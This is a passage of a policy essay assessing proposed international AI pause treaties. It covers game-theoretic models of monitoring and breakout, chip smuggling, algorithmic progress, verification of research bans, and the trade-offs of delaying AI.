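The figure of 2.5 assumes that survival is worth 1 to a country, that full control of the future is worth another 4, and that the two countries would share control equally, so each gets 2. Cooperation carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race.

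If inspectors expose a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. If the probability of this is *q*, breaking out is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*). Once *q* reaches 32%, that is no better than the 2.5 a country gets by keeping to the limit. So even fairly weak inspection can remove the incentive to cheat, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 in monitoring, more than three times the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

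The limit gets harder to enforce over time. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after two years each country has 16 times as much as at the start. A follower that breaks out at that point does its own research four times as fast as one that breaks out at the start, and catches the leader in less than half the time. Inspectors therefore have to expose it sooner, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Expected findings per month needed to deter a breakout | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
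|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The models haven't changed by then, so the gap between them is the same as on the first day.

In the model, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 by default. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. If, instead, only the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because a follower could no longer catch up before the 36-month pause ends.

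Other changes shorten the agreement:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader's own breakout also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan assumes nearly all the inputs, including the values of survival and control, the cost of monitoring, the chances of catastrophe, the growth of compute, and the follower's lag and catch-up time. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman worry about. The dates therefore can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan's argument that growing stocks of chips make a frozen gap less safe is much more convincing.

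In the model, if a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather stay paused than restart. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Restarting becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments frightened enough to sign a pause may need a way to punish cheating other than racing again.

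### Five years against the clock

Plan A's pause is planned to last 60 months, about twice as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's example even when the cost of monitoring is halved. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if nobody had found a way to make superintelligence safe by then.

Plan A also removes the lead that gives the countries in Gan's model time to respond. It deliberately lets followers catch up by publishing research, so that no one country or company controls the best AI. But any breakout between equals immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a breakout needs a year's worth of full-speed progress to be decisive, but never starts if it needs only six months' worth.

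But Gan assumes that a cheating state can secretly use its ordinary research programme, including the chips it adds during the pause. Under Plan A, new chips go straight from monitored factories to monitored data centres. If that works, a secret project has only the chips it hid at the start, and the danger from cheating grows very little as the pause continues.

A government could still break the deal openly by expelling the inspectors and taking over its own data centres. The other side would know at once, but both would have far more compute than when the deal began. *Additional research for Plan A* credits Tom Davidson with the objection that this extra compute is "dry tinder", and suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more than algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. This version seems better than relying on governments to destroy their own data centres.

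Past treaties suggest that an open break is the more likely ending. Alexander notes that START and New START lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine helped end them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept its main commitments when the United States left in 2018. Even when good verification shows that a rival is complying, a new president may abandon the deal.

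Alexander uses these examples to argue against a much longer pause, because if a pause collapses, the race that follows could be worse than one governments plan for. MIRI's researchers would answer that restarting on schedule is no safer if nobody has solved the problem by then.

### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could trace many of the others through sales records.

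Smuggled chips are harder to find because their records are false or missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price in the MIRI draft, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. Still, researchers spotted the gap in ordinary trade statistics, so smuggling on this scale leaves traces.

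A cheat that hid 1.5% of the chips would also progress slowly. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of the chips would work at about 12% of full speed and need more than eight years to make a year's normal progress. This roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would take over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

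The estimate is less reassuring if the project can steal a powerful model instead of training one. Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments may also refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Barnett suggests checking them through satellite images, electricity use and sales records instead. These might reveal a large training centre, but probably not a small cluster running a stolen model.

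### Better algorithms

Even perfect control of chips wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times more compute than a treaty allows. Better algorithms would bring it under the limit in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in less than 14 months at the fast rate.

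This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, but research is much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of those improvements with fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

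Scher lists 28 measures that might help, some of them only preventive. Spying and whistleblowers, both old methods, are the most useful for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so recruiting many of them for a secret project would be hard to hide.

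Scher prefers automated checks for known companies. AI tools could search a company's code for forbidden research and report only violations. Inspectors could also check any training in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm using eight chips, but running it in the monitored data centres would reveal it.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10% would turn the four years in the example above into about 40, and the 14 months into about 11 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the people most willing to break the law might also be the most committed.

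Automated research would undermine much of this. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, a secret project needs only chips, and it has no researchers who might blow the whistle or seek asylum. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes research public, so that governments can see dangerous ideas and agree to ban them. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that publishing ideas spreads them to everyone, including people outside the deal. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both are right, and whether to publish depends on how many chips a dangerous discovery would need. Inspectors can stop people from using a discovery that needs a large data centre, but publishing one that needs only a few chips could be a disaster.

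### Who would hold the power

Scher warns that governments could also use some treaty-checking tools for political repression. These include software that watches employees' computers, lie detectors, and classifiers that read what people ask AI models. The classifiers are the most worrying because they would affect the most people. Whistleblower rewards and chip counting carry much less of this risk.

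A treaty would also give two governments unusual power over everyone else. The MIRI draft starts with a council of the United States and China, to make decisions quickly. Plan A would let each country regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator, but the two powers would still set the ceiling on capability. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return. The essay *AI 2040* objects that the deal has no decision procedures. This gap is serious because, if raising the ceiling requires both governments to agree, either could demand concessions on Taiwan or trade for its consent.

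A race could also concentrate power, and with fewer checks. The winner might control systems that nobody outside one company or government had examined. Plan A's publication rules would at least let outsiders see which values developers train into their models. Concern about concentrated power is a stronger objection to the MIRI draft, which might keep a large monitoring system in place for decades.

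### What people would give up

Both proposals would delay some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs would mean giving up useful new abilities and America's technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Critics who want faster progress attack Plan A on similar grounds, although Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In his scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The MIRI draft would sacrifice more than Plan A because it stops AI at roughly today's abilities.

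About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is far more than anyone can promise, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.75% should not.

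The comparison also shows why a delay should be used to learn about safety. Unless the agreement lasts forever, a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety has nearly all the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

### How long a limit will remain possible

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Chips are spreading to more owners and countries, and researchers keep publishing ways to train models across scattered chips. Algorithms are also improving, and nobody can withdraw an idea once it has been published.

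Creating a model that is too dangerous to use would be the hardest change to undo. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and developers save many copies during training. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Limits on training would then no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run the model.

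Nobody knows when any of these changes would go too far, so Barnett recommends acting early. Barnett, like the researchers behind the draft treaty, works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but this advice doesn't depend on wanting one. Governments could start by finding out who owns large numbers of chips, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities, and paying for research on monitoring devices. The United States and China could also tell each other where their main AI data centres are, which would be easy to check because they are hard to hide.

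Other steps conflict with policies that governments already have. Barnett wants new chips to report their location and stop working if they can't, and wants to keep advanced chipmaking in a few places. The US government might support both ideas because they would help it enforce export controls, but Chinese buyers could see them as another reason to choose Huawei. If China then built a large chip industry of its own, monitors could no longer track most of the world's chips from a few factories, and China would have to let foreign inspectors into its plants.
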